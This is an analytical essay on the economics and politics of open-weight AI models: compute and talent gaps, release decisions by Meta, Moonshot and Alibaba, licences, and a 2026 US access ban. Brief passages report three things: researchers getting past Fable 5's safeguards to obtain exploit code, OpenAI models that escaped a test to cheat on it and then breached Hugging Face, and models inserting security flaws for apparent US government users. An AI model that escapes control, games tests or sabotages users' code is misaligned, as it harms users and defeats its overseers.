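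Released weights also leave out the failed experiments. A laboratory might try twenty ideas before finding two that work on a large model, and outsiders can't learn about the other eighteen directly from the finished weights. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more on experiments than on final runs. If published models and papers were enough to copy the leaders, the two Chinese companies wouldn't have to spend so much finding out what works.

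In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that as developers rely more on training models through trial and error on real tasks, they will likely gain more from having many people use their products for work. A closed developer can see where its coding agent failed and what the programmer did next. Lambert expects this to be the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate open ones. When thirty companies host an open model, its developer sees only the requests that come to its own service. Moonshot gets some feedback through its own subscriptions and coding tool, but it admits that people will find K3 clearly less satisfying to use than the two leading closed models of the time.

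A release doesn't include the people who made the model, either. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies still pay about twice as much after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and Epoch guesses that pay is part of the reason.

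Meta's experience suggests that having plenty of chips doesn't make up for lacking the right people. At the end of 2025 it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was renting. Many of them ran its feeds and advertising, but Meta could still have given its AI researchers far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Its Llama models fell behind anyway, and in 2025 Zuckerberg was offering leading researchers enormous pay packages.

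### Whether openness entrenches large firms

Some critics go further and argue that openness can strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. In the best-known version of this argument, the researchers David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker say that even the most open models don't let the public participate in any meaningful way while a few firms hold the capacity to train and run them. Outsiders can use and improve an open model, but only on those firms' terms, and the firms benefit from the improvements. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes a similar view among critics, who call the practice "open washing", but takes a more mixed position itself. It predicts that competition for leadership in AI will give companies further down the supply chain some real benefits.

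Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, tested this idea where it should be weakest, on software that lets people run models on their own machines. They studied llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run Meta's Llama on ordinary computers. Gerganov wanted to bring AI "from the cloud to the device". The program now supports many other models, and several popular applications are built on it.

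The researchers classified 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026 and worked out who employed the contributors. Independent volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026. Company employees and the core team made most of the rest. About 800 changes concerned Nvidia's chips, more than any other maker's, and Apple's were second with about 420. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for downloading open models. Lee and colleagues conclude that local use widens access to AI but moves control to chip makers and model distributors, while volunteers and the owners of models bear much of the burden of making the models run.

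The study makes a good case that powerful firms shape open software too, but it is less persuasive as evidence that they have captured it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that counting changes doesn't measure how many people use a feature or how much money anyone makes from it. A company that pays engineers to support its own chips is also giving users something they want. By March 2026 the program could run on 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from AMD, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm, which have little or no place in the cloud market. Someone who objects to Hugging Face's influence can copy the code and develop it separately, though they would need skilled people to maintain it.

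There is strong evidence that openness leaves the ownership of compute as concentrated as before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that differences in compute, data and expertise also create hierarchies among the users of open models. But to show that openness also makes large firms more powerful than they would otherwise be, critics would have to compare the present with a world in which the same firms owned the same chips and nobody published any weights. Those firms might well be stronger in that world, because customers would depend on them for models as well as for chips.

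Suppose a hundred start-ups drop a closed model and run an open one on rented chips. The closed developer loses their business, and cloud companies gain some of it. The start-ups are better off if the cloud market is more competitive than the model market. Menlo estimates that three companies had 88% of American enterprise spending on model access in late 2025, while Epoch estimates that five companies owned 71% of the chips. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the start-ups have moved to a somewhat less concentrated market. The start-ups can also switch suppliers more easily, because moving the same weights to another company's machines requires far less retesting than adopting a new model.

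Cloud companies do even better if they own a closed model as well as the chips. Google, for example, loses a Gemini sale when a customer chooses an open model, but it may then rent that customer the chips to run it. Open weights therefore take little from such a company, while they hurt a rival that sells only a model. This is the strongest case for the argument that openness entrenches large firms, because widespread open release could leave the owners of compute as the only companies that reliably make money.

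### How DeepSeek and Moonshot came close with fewer chips

Some companies have done very well without much compute, which is the best evidence against emphasizing it so heavily. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1. It guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched in mathematics and science, took about ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative. Moonshot then came close to the frontier with K3 while it had too few chips to serve its own customers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, had trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights that matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's February releases. Meituan says it used only Chinese-made chips. Lambert, who follows these companies closely, is surprised that the difference in compute hasn't produced a widening gap in capability.

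A study by Mertens and colleagues suggests that training compute largely determines how well the best models perform. It separates the effect of compute from the effects of methods that spread through the whole field, the efficiency of particular companies, and features of individual models. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the study's first period and 88% in its last. Between those periods, the top models' training compute grew by a factor of about 5,000.

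The figures come from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though a mathematics test gave broadly similar results. The data stop in March 2025 and count only the compute used in the main training run, so they miss most of the trial-and-error training that follows it, which has grown a lot since that date.

A developer with far less compute than the leader can still be only months behind, because the frontier moves so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier training runs grows four to five times a year. Mertens and colleagues find that shared improvements in method increased effective compute a further 7.5-fold over about nineteen months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Together, these increase the leader's effective compute about 16-fold a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's compute is therefore where the leader was about ten months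 ago, when the leader had a tenth of its present effective compute. With a third of the leader's compute, the follower would be about five months behind.

The observed lag is 8 to 10 months on Epoch's private tests and 4 to 6 on its public ones. The private figure is close to what a tenfold shortage of compute would produce by itself. The shorter lag on public tests could be due to the followers' skill, distillation or tuning for the tests. This calculation is rough, because nobody knows the true gap in compute for each pair of models and the growth rates come from the period before reasoning models took over. But it shows that compute could be the main thing separating leaders from followers even when the lag is only a few months. If the leader's effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the same tenfold shortage would put the follower 20 months behind.

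Skill counts too. Mertens and colleagues found that some companies get far more out of each unit of compute than others, especially with small models. DeepSeek doesn't stand out in their data. They estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft, which specialised in small models. Part of a company's apparent efficiency may also come from learning from someone else's stronger model. Even within one company, some models were 41 times as efficient as others, so it seems unlikely that any laboratory has a secret method it can apply at will.

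The people who can do this work are scarce, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't employ all of them. DeepSeek hires good researchers for half the pay, Lambert credits the developers of open models in general with "abundant talent", and a food-delivery company could assemble a team good enough to get within months of the frontier. This helps the anti-monopoly argument, because a determined newcomer can find the staff, but it still has to find the chips. A team three times as efficient as the leader, with a tenth of its compute, has about 30% of the leader's effective compute. That puts it in a respectable position to follow the leader but a poor one to overtake it.

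Low revenue makes it hard for Chinese AI firms to escape the chip shortage. The six leading firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they have much less to spend on the next model even when chips are for sale.

Compute may also start to replace some of the talent. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on tuning code for its chips in the last stages of development. By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. If AI agents come to do most of the research, a laboratory will be able to add researchers by adding chips. The talented team with little compute that kept up in 2025 would then be competing against a rival that could run thousands of equally talented AI researchers at once.

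## Why companies release weights and why they stop

A company that publishes one model hasn't promised to publish the next. If every open developer stopped today, people would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro for good. But at the recent rate of one frontier release every 51 days, closed developers would bring out about seven newer models within a year. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in May 2026 that many people, companies and governments want open models, but that supply is "fully dictated by economics".

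### What a company gains by giving a model away

The cost of publishing a model depends on how much better it is than the ones people can already download. Suppose a company handles ten million tasks a month at a cost of $3 each. If a free model does the work equally well, competing hosts already charge about $3 per task, so the company makes almost no profit on its own model and loses almost nothing by publishing it. If its model's work is worth $5 more per task, the company can charge $8 and make $50 million a month. Most of that profit would disappear once other hosts had the weights, so publishing would have to bring in about $50 million a month some other way.

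Once somebody else publishes an equally good model, a company loses the $50 million whether or not it publishes its own. Companies therefore have good reason to publish models that are a few months old, and each release reduces what the next company would lose by publishing. If the leading open developers stopped, the models just behind theirs would become worth selling, and the companies that own them would have less reason to publish.

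A company that doesn't sell access to models can release weights to make that access cheaper, at the expense of a rival that does sell it. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Nolan quotes Zuckerberg as saying in 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. But a company can also undercut its rivals' prices without releasing weights. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta kept closed, points out that Meta and Google can subsidise their models from advertising. Meta also has more to lose from releasing weights now. In September 2026 it launched a personal agent with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

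Open weights also attract developers, who build tools around a model and find its faults. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used an earlier Kimi model to generate early training data for its open model Inkling. Such uses are good publicity for Moonshot, though they also helped a rival. A company with the best model needs this help less, because the model's quality will attract developers.

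Companies that sell chips or hosting have a more lasting motive to release weights, since customers still need hardware when the weights are free. Nvidia and Amazon both publish their own models. But neither has much reason to ruin the closed laboratories, because those laboratories use enormous numbers of chips and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

A company that is behind or little known can use open weights to find users. A bank that would never send its data to a Chinese start-up may be willing to run the start-up's model on its own servers. Once the company has a reputation and paying subscribers, free copies of its model start to compete with its paid service.

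The EU's AI Act adds a smaller incentive by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties, unless regulators consider them a systemic risk. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta published its Llama models from 2023 onwards, but Zuckerberg never promised to do so indefinitely. In 2024 he said on a podcast that a big enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. Nolan took Zuckerberg's more guarded statement of July 2025 as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

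In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama, whose reception had been middling, and reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include open models too. Muse Spark lagged in coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*, so Meta began withholding weights before it had caught up with the leading models. It had just spent heavily on a new laboratory, and the hope of earning money from the results may have been reason enough.

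Meta returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. Meta promised to open a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, next, and Axios reported that its weights would follow "in coming weeks". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Muse Spark 1.2 as the most advanced model Meta had on the market.

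The promised weights took a little over nine weeks to arrive. On 2 September Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and wouldn't say whether it would publish that model's weights. In mid-October it unveiled a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Then, on 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the promised release. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the August model with extra safety training. Meta kept its promise, but the model it released had been its best in August and was now well behind its strongest.

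By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open, it was giving up little by doing so. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the model scored 76.4 on one coding test in Meta's own results, while Kimi K3, already free to download, scored 85. Muse Spark Open did beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools. Meta had more to lose by publishing Muse Wonder. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and level with OpenAI's and Google's best models.

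Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta doesn't usually open its most powerful models, for reasons of safety and capability, but intends to keep opening good ones (Yicai, *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源*, 2026). The safety reason may well be sincere. But caution and profit are both reasons to publish an older model, so we can't tell from Meta's record which matters more.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasts Meta's policy of keeping its top models closed and releasing less powerful ones openly with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Keeping an announced model closed isn't the same as keeping it secret, but Meta, which makes the anti-monopoly argument most loudly, now follows roughly the same policy as Google.

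### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

Chinese developers supply most of the strongest open models, and their reasons for releasing them vary. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work, so it could give models away without needing to earn much from them. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* names DeepSeek as an exception to a general tightening of licences, because its terms became more permissive. DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 suggests that income matters more to it now.

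Moonshot depends on investors. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion, when its annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million, according to Fortune. It can keep relying on investors as long as they expect it to earn much more later, but that expectation is also a reason to charge for future models. Lambert predicted in May that Chinese open developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in November therefore doesn't refute his prediction.

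Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 but withheld those of its successor, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with open weights, so Alibaba had opened that line for only one generation. This makes the change less of a reversal than it sounds in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, where Stan (2026) presents it as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba says it will still publish smaller Qwen4 models.

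Alibaba also had more to gain from keeping the new model's weights private. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the model outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding, although it came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement. On Alibaba's own test of office work, a redesigned network helped cut the cost of a task from $4.43 to $1.67. If Alibaba had released the weights, any hosting company could have offered the same efficiency. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it owns a large cloud business, so the chance to sell hosting is not always a strong enough reason to release weights.

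When all of Meta's Muse models were still closed, Alderson warned that developers who used to publish their best models might, within a year, keep most of them closed. Since then, Meta and Alibaba have kept their strongest models closed, but Moonshot has published two very good ones, and Amazon and the American start-up Reflection have begun releasing open models. Lambert estimated in October that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one.

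Having many suppliers makes a complete halt unlikely, although their decisions are linked. They raise money from investors who watch the same news, and what each gives up by releasing its weights depends on what the others have released. If six developers each had a 30% chance of stopping in a given year and decided independently, the chance of all six stopping would be 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. The links between them probably make the real chance higher. The anti-monopoly argument also depends on releases close to the frontier, which only one or two companies provide at a time, so losing Moonshot alone would matter a great deal.

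### Licences that make large hosts pay

A company can also publish weights but restrict who makes money from them. Meta's Llama 3 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes this condition as suspending use until Meta agrees. The threshold was so high that it affected only a handful of giant rivals.

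Newer licences affect far more companies. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, only required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Willison. K3's licence, a year later, added the requirement that hosts with over $20 million in annual revenue sign a separate agreement. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has the same threshold for hosts, according to Riley. Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month, but a large cloud company exceeds either figure.

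Most businesses can ignore these clauses. TechInformed notes that K3's conditions don't apply to internal use, so a manufacturer can run the model for its own staff without a deal. Meta also permits internal research and applications, but prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Its terms extend to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs. Lambert thinks many people will ignore the licence and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. He says almost nobody has complied with earlier rules about displaying a model's name.

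The hosting clauses matter most for prices. According to the newsletter Interconnected, Moonshot will probably get a share of hosts' revenue. The newsletter links this change to the cost of training K3 and the prospect of Moonshot going public. Suppose a host spends $5 to produce a million tokens. If Moonshot takes 20% of the price, the host must charge $6.25 to break even. If Moonshot takes 60%, the host must charge $12.50, not far below Moonshot's own price of $15. Several companies would still offer the model, but they would compete over only a small part of the price, and Moonshot would control the rest. If Moonshot's share were high enough, the arrangement would resemble a closed model sold through authorised dealers.

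Hosts can undercut Moonshot without its permission only while their revenue stays below the limit. Together, seven hosts just under that limit could sell at most $140 million of access a year. That much competition is a real constraint on a company with Moonshot's revenue, but a weak one if demand keeps growing.

Revenue sharing pays for the next model, so a customer who wants both competition today and another release next year might accept the 20% version. Interconnected argues that revenue sharing is politically risky while Washington debates restrictions on Chinese models. A host that shares revenue has to keep paying Moonshot, which the US government might sanction, while a host with freely licensed weights needs nothing more from the company.

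### Whether open weights drive away investment

In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that open weights could cause the centralisation their advocates fear. In his view, they discourage private investment in AI, which leaves the state to provide it.

Investors pay for a frontier model because they expect it to earn more than it costs. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the model then earns $200 million a month until someone publishes an equally good one. If that takes six months, the company earns $1.2 billion and makes a profit, but if it takes only four, the company earns $800 million and loses money. If private companies stopped building such models, a government that wanted them for defence or prestige would have to pay for them, and it would probably expect to decide how people used them.

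This argument is awkward for advocates, because the short lag that makes open models a good check on closed companies also gives those companies less time to recover their costs. Closed rivals also compete with each other, but they have their own training costs to recover, so they can't sell at running cost forever, as a company that hosts somebody else's free model can.

So far, though, open models haven't put investors off. Anthropic's spending on compute has soared since 2023, even though open models stayed within months of the frontier for most of that time. Customers have kept paying more for the best models, and a new one can win business before anyone copies it. Alderson compares open models to generic medicines, which push drug companies to earn their money from newer treatments. But AI companies don't have the years without copies that a patent guarantees a drug company, or even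 a guarantee of four months. Ball could also reply that investment would have been higher still without open models, or that it will collapse if the lag shrinks, though the spending so far shows no sign of either.

The damage seems more likely to reach open developers first, because they also have to pay for training but earn much less from the result. If they lost their funding, they would fall further behind closed companies, whose profits would recover, and private investment in the frontier would become more attractive again. That would prevent the outcome Ball describes, but by weakening the check that open models provide.

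The weakest step in Ball's objection is the one from less private investment to state provision. Meta can pay for models from advertising and Nvidia from chip sales, so neither has to recover the whole cost from the models' customers. A government could also subsidise several competing developers without owning any of them. Closing the weights doesn't prevent state control either. Alderson worries that if the open releases end, only a handful of companies will remain, and that China may merge its own into one or two state-approved laboratories, as it did with its train makers. A government can take over three companies more easily than thirty. Ball's objection is a good reason to ask who will pay for training, but it doesn't show that fewer open models would mean less central control.

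### Paying for models in other ways

Supply would be less fragile if some of the money came from people who wanted the weights published. Lambert expects new funding structures to emerge as more organisations realise that they can't rely on a single company for access to AI. Users of open models are an obvious source of funding. A thousand businesses paying $500,000 a year each would raise $500 million, enough to train a strong model if the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s cost estimate is right. But every business could download the model whether or not it had paid, so each would be tempted to let the others pay.

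Governments can solve that problem with tax funding, and Switzerland's public consortium has already produced an open model. Twenty governments contributing $100 million each could match the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May, but Anthropic spends about five times that on compute in a single quarter. A public developer of this size would probably remain behind the leading companies, but it wouldn't have to stop releasing weights when its models became worth selling.

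Members of a consortium can also contribute chips instead of money. In federated training, each member trains a copy of the model on its own machines and data. The members periodically combine their changes to the weights, without having to share their data. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is pursuing this approach with Project Tapestry.

Distance makes ordinary training slow, because machines have to exchange updates after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If a training step takes ten seconds, the machines spend 94% of their time waiting. If they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, they wait about 3% of the time. But the members' copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse.

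Ten members with 5,000 chips each would have 50,000 in total, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 and 3% of what it was using two years later. They could train a useful model with that, particularly if they had data that no company could buy, such as hospital records or text in languages that are rare online. To train a frontier model, they would need far more members or much better methods.

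Shared ownership of a model doesn't remove the motives for withholding its weights. A company in a consortium may want to keep the best version for itself, and a government may decide that a model is too useful to share with its rivals. The members can reduce this risk by agreeing before training starts to publish the weights unless the model fails a safety test, and by giving each member a full copy throughout the project. A member that changed its mind would then have to persuade all the others to keep their copies private.

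## Open weights as a check on governments

People who call open weights a check on governments argue that no government can cut people off from a model they have already downloaded, and that widely available models keep any one state from dominating others through AI. The first claim became more persuasive in June 2026, when the US government cut users off from Anthropic's best public model for nearly three weeks.

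### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners, who could use it to find and fix software flaws. That Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

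Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but outsiders also objected to the order. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

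On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) began offering a new model, GLM-5.2, to its subscribers. It published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai cited the ban as evidence that nobody could rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the order, but the ban gave it a strong selling point.

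The US government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

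### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face breach

In July an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions with closed models, through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving Hugging Face's systems. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were trying to cheat on it.

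The companies' own safeguards hindered Hugging Face, not the government's June order. Fable 5 had been back for about two weeks when Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The Next Web nevertheless presents the breach as a sequel to the order, with a Chinese model filling the gap Washington had left. The order may have contributed indirectly, since Anthropic's new filter blocked more harmless requests, but Hugging Face didn't name the models it tried. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, though it also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on closed ones.

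### What a downloaded copy protects

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models. Nobody could have switched off every copy of GLM-5.2 that way after 16 June. Z.ai could have stopped selling access, and a government could have told cloud companies to stop hosting the model, but an organisation with its own copy and its own chips could have kept running it. A closed provider can't assure customers of continued access in the same way, because it has to obey its government whatever it has promised them.

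This protection mostly helps people who prepare. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, which take up 1.51 terabytes at two bytes each and fill the memory of eleven Nvidia H200 chips. A business that lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening would have struggled to get GLM-5.2 running by Monday. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model before they need it.

Suppose a firm loses $40,000 for every day it goes without AI, and could rent sixteen H200s as a standby for about $420,000 a year. A 19-day outage would cost it $760,000, so a standby that fully replaced the lost model would pay for itself if such outages happened more often than about once every 22 months. The firm could also use the chips between outages, which would make the standby more worthwhile, but GLM-5.2 might not be able to do everything Fable 5 did.

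Most customers had an easier fallback than open weights in June, because the order didn't affect Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and many could switch to one of those. Open weights would have mattered far more if Washington had barred foreigners from every advanced American model. After June, a foreign government can't dismiss such a ban as far-fetched.

A downloaded model would also fall behind closed models if open releases stopped. Mozilla's estimates imply that after a year, closed models could handle tasks nearly eight times as long as the last open model could (1.74 × 2^(12/5.5) ≈ 7.9).

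The events of June and July gave users no power over the next model. The US government could still hold up Anthropic's next release, and Anthropic had promised to show the government such models earlier. Z.ai alone would decide whether to publish a successor to GLM-5.2, within the limits Beijing set. A German hospital with GLM-5.2 on its servers could count on keeping that model, but it had no more say than before over later ones.

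### What Washington considered against Chinese models

A government that can't recall weights can still make them illegal or risky to use. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, officials considered several ways to do this in 2025. They considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. They also considered an official security warning, new supply-chain rules, and an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these plans.

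Kimi K3 revived them in July 2026. When the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for restrictions, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them. Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go public, and restrictions could have removed a cheap competitor, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. Amodei insists that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights.

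Critics doubted that a ban would work. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it puzzling that officials would use export controls to limit what American companies buy from abroad. Amodei objects that people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

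Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes a version of the ban that avoids some of these problems. In an interview with Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he suggested barring American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, American cloud companies from hosting their models, and anyone from running those models on American chips. Individuals who downloaded a model wouldn't face prison. McGuire worries about Chinese models writing code for American businesses, citing evidence that they are more likely to insert security flaws when the user appears to be a US government employee. Fine-tuning might remove this behaviour, but nobody could confirm that by looking at the weights.

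That is a good reason to keep such models away from sensitive code, but a weaker reason to stop a travel agency from using them to translate hotel reviews. McGuire's plan would probably work fairly well at getting Chinese models out of American companies. A bank won't run an illegal model to save money. Individuals could keep their copies, but few own the dozen H200s needed to hold Kimi K3. Open weights therefore protect a business much better against a foreign government than against its own, whose laws it has to obey.

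After the industry outcry, the administration set aside the harshest measures and focused on making American models more competitive. In August it adopted a voluntary scheme under which developers can submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the unpublished text explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials left Chinese models to separate negotiations.

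They did impose one narrower ban. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that an order from late July, which became public on 19 October, requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on its models. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) expects those tools to be hard to track. The government's stated concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and flaws in its iPhone app. Neither would affect an agency that ran the weights on its own machines, although the government also considers the models themselves a threat. Private companies and individuals can still use the models.

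### A model that a state trains in secret

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei argued in a post for Anthropic that banning open models would miss the most serious danger. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China the most capable threat. Its most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret and gives only to the army for drones and to the security ministry for surveillance. Outsiders could never download that model, so Amodei thinks it makes no difference to this danger whether Chinese companies publish the weights of other models.

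He thinks chips matter much more. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, so he concludes that China can't overtake the United States without American hardware. He wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and large-scale distillation. He also wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

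Amodei is right that open releases can't expose a state's or a company's secret model, but open weights are still relevant. If a country under threat can download a model nearly as good as the attacker's secret one, it can find and repair flaws in its own power grid and phone networks before the attacker can exploit them. How much this helps depends on the lag between the two models and the defender's compute. Open releases could also help the attacker, particularly if the best ones came from its rivals.

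The evidence on chips mostly fits Amodei's argument. McGuire says the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, and that a joint American and British assessment put K3 about six months behind US models in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2 is a possible counterexample. Z.ai is on a US blacklist and purportedly trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5*. But GLM-5.2 ranked first only among models that anyone could download. This suggests that a good team can follow the frontier closely on Chinese chips, which is compatible with Amodei's claim that China can't overtake the leader with them.

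The United States could also train a model in secret, and holding China back would leave fewer rivals able to respond. Amodei's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who trust American institutions with the lead. A company in Brazil that lost Fable 5 overnight has some reason to trust them less. Anthropic would also gain commercially from limits on chips and distillation, because they would hurt some of its cheapest competitors. Amodei says that he has held these views for years and that protecting American companies was never his goal.

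### Independence for smaller countries

Most countries have no prospect of matching the United States or China in AI. They can more realistically hope to keep their hospitals, tax offices and businesses running if one of the two cuts off their access. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares using closed models to renting and using open models to owning. Its author works for Reflection, which publishes open models, but people with less commercial interest make a similar case. In *Openness in AI development*, published by the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) calls openness a path to long-term independence. "Owning" is a slight exaggeration, since a country that downloads a model owns a copy but not the means to build its successor.

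That successor may well come from China. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. Sharma argues that the strategy in both cases is to get foreign customers to build on Chinese technology, sell them everything that goes with it, and benefit from their dependence. The comparison only partly fits, because a phone network needs spare parts and updates from its manufacturer, while a downloaded model keeps working without them and can run on anyone's chips. But a country that has built its public services around one family of models will want the next version, and China could refuse to supply it.

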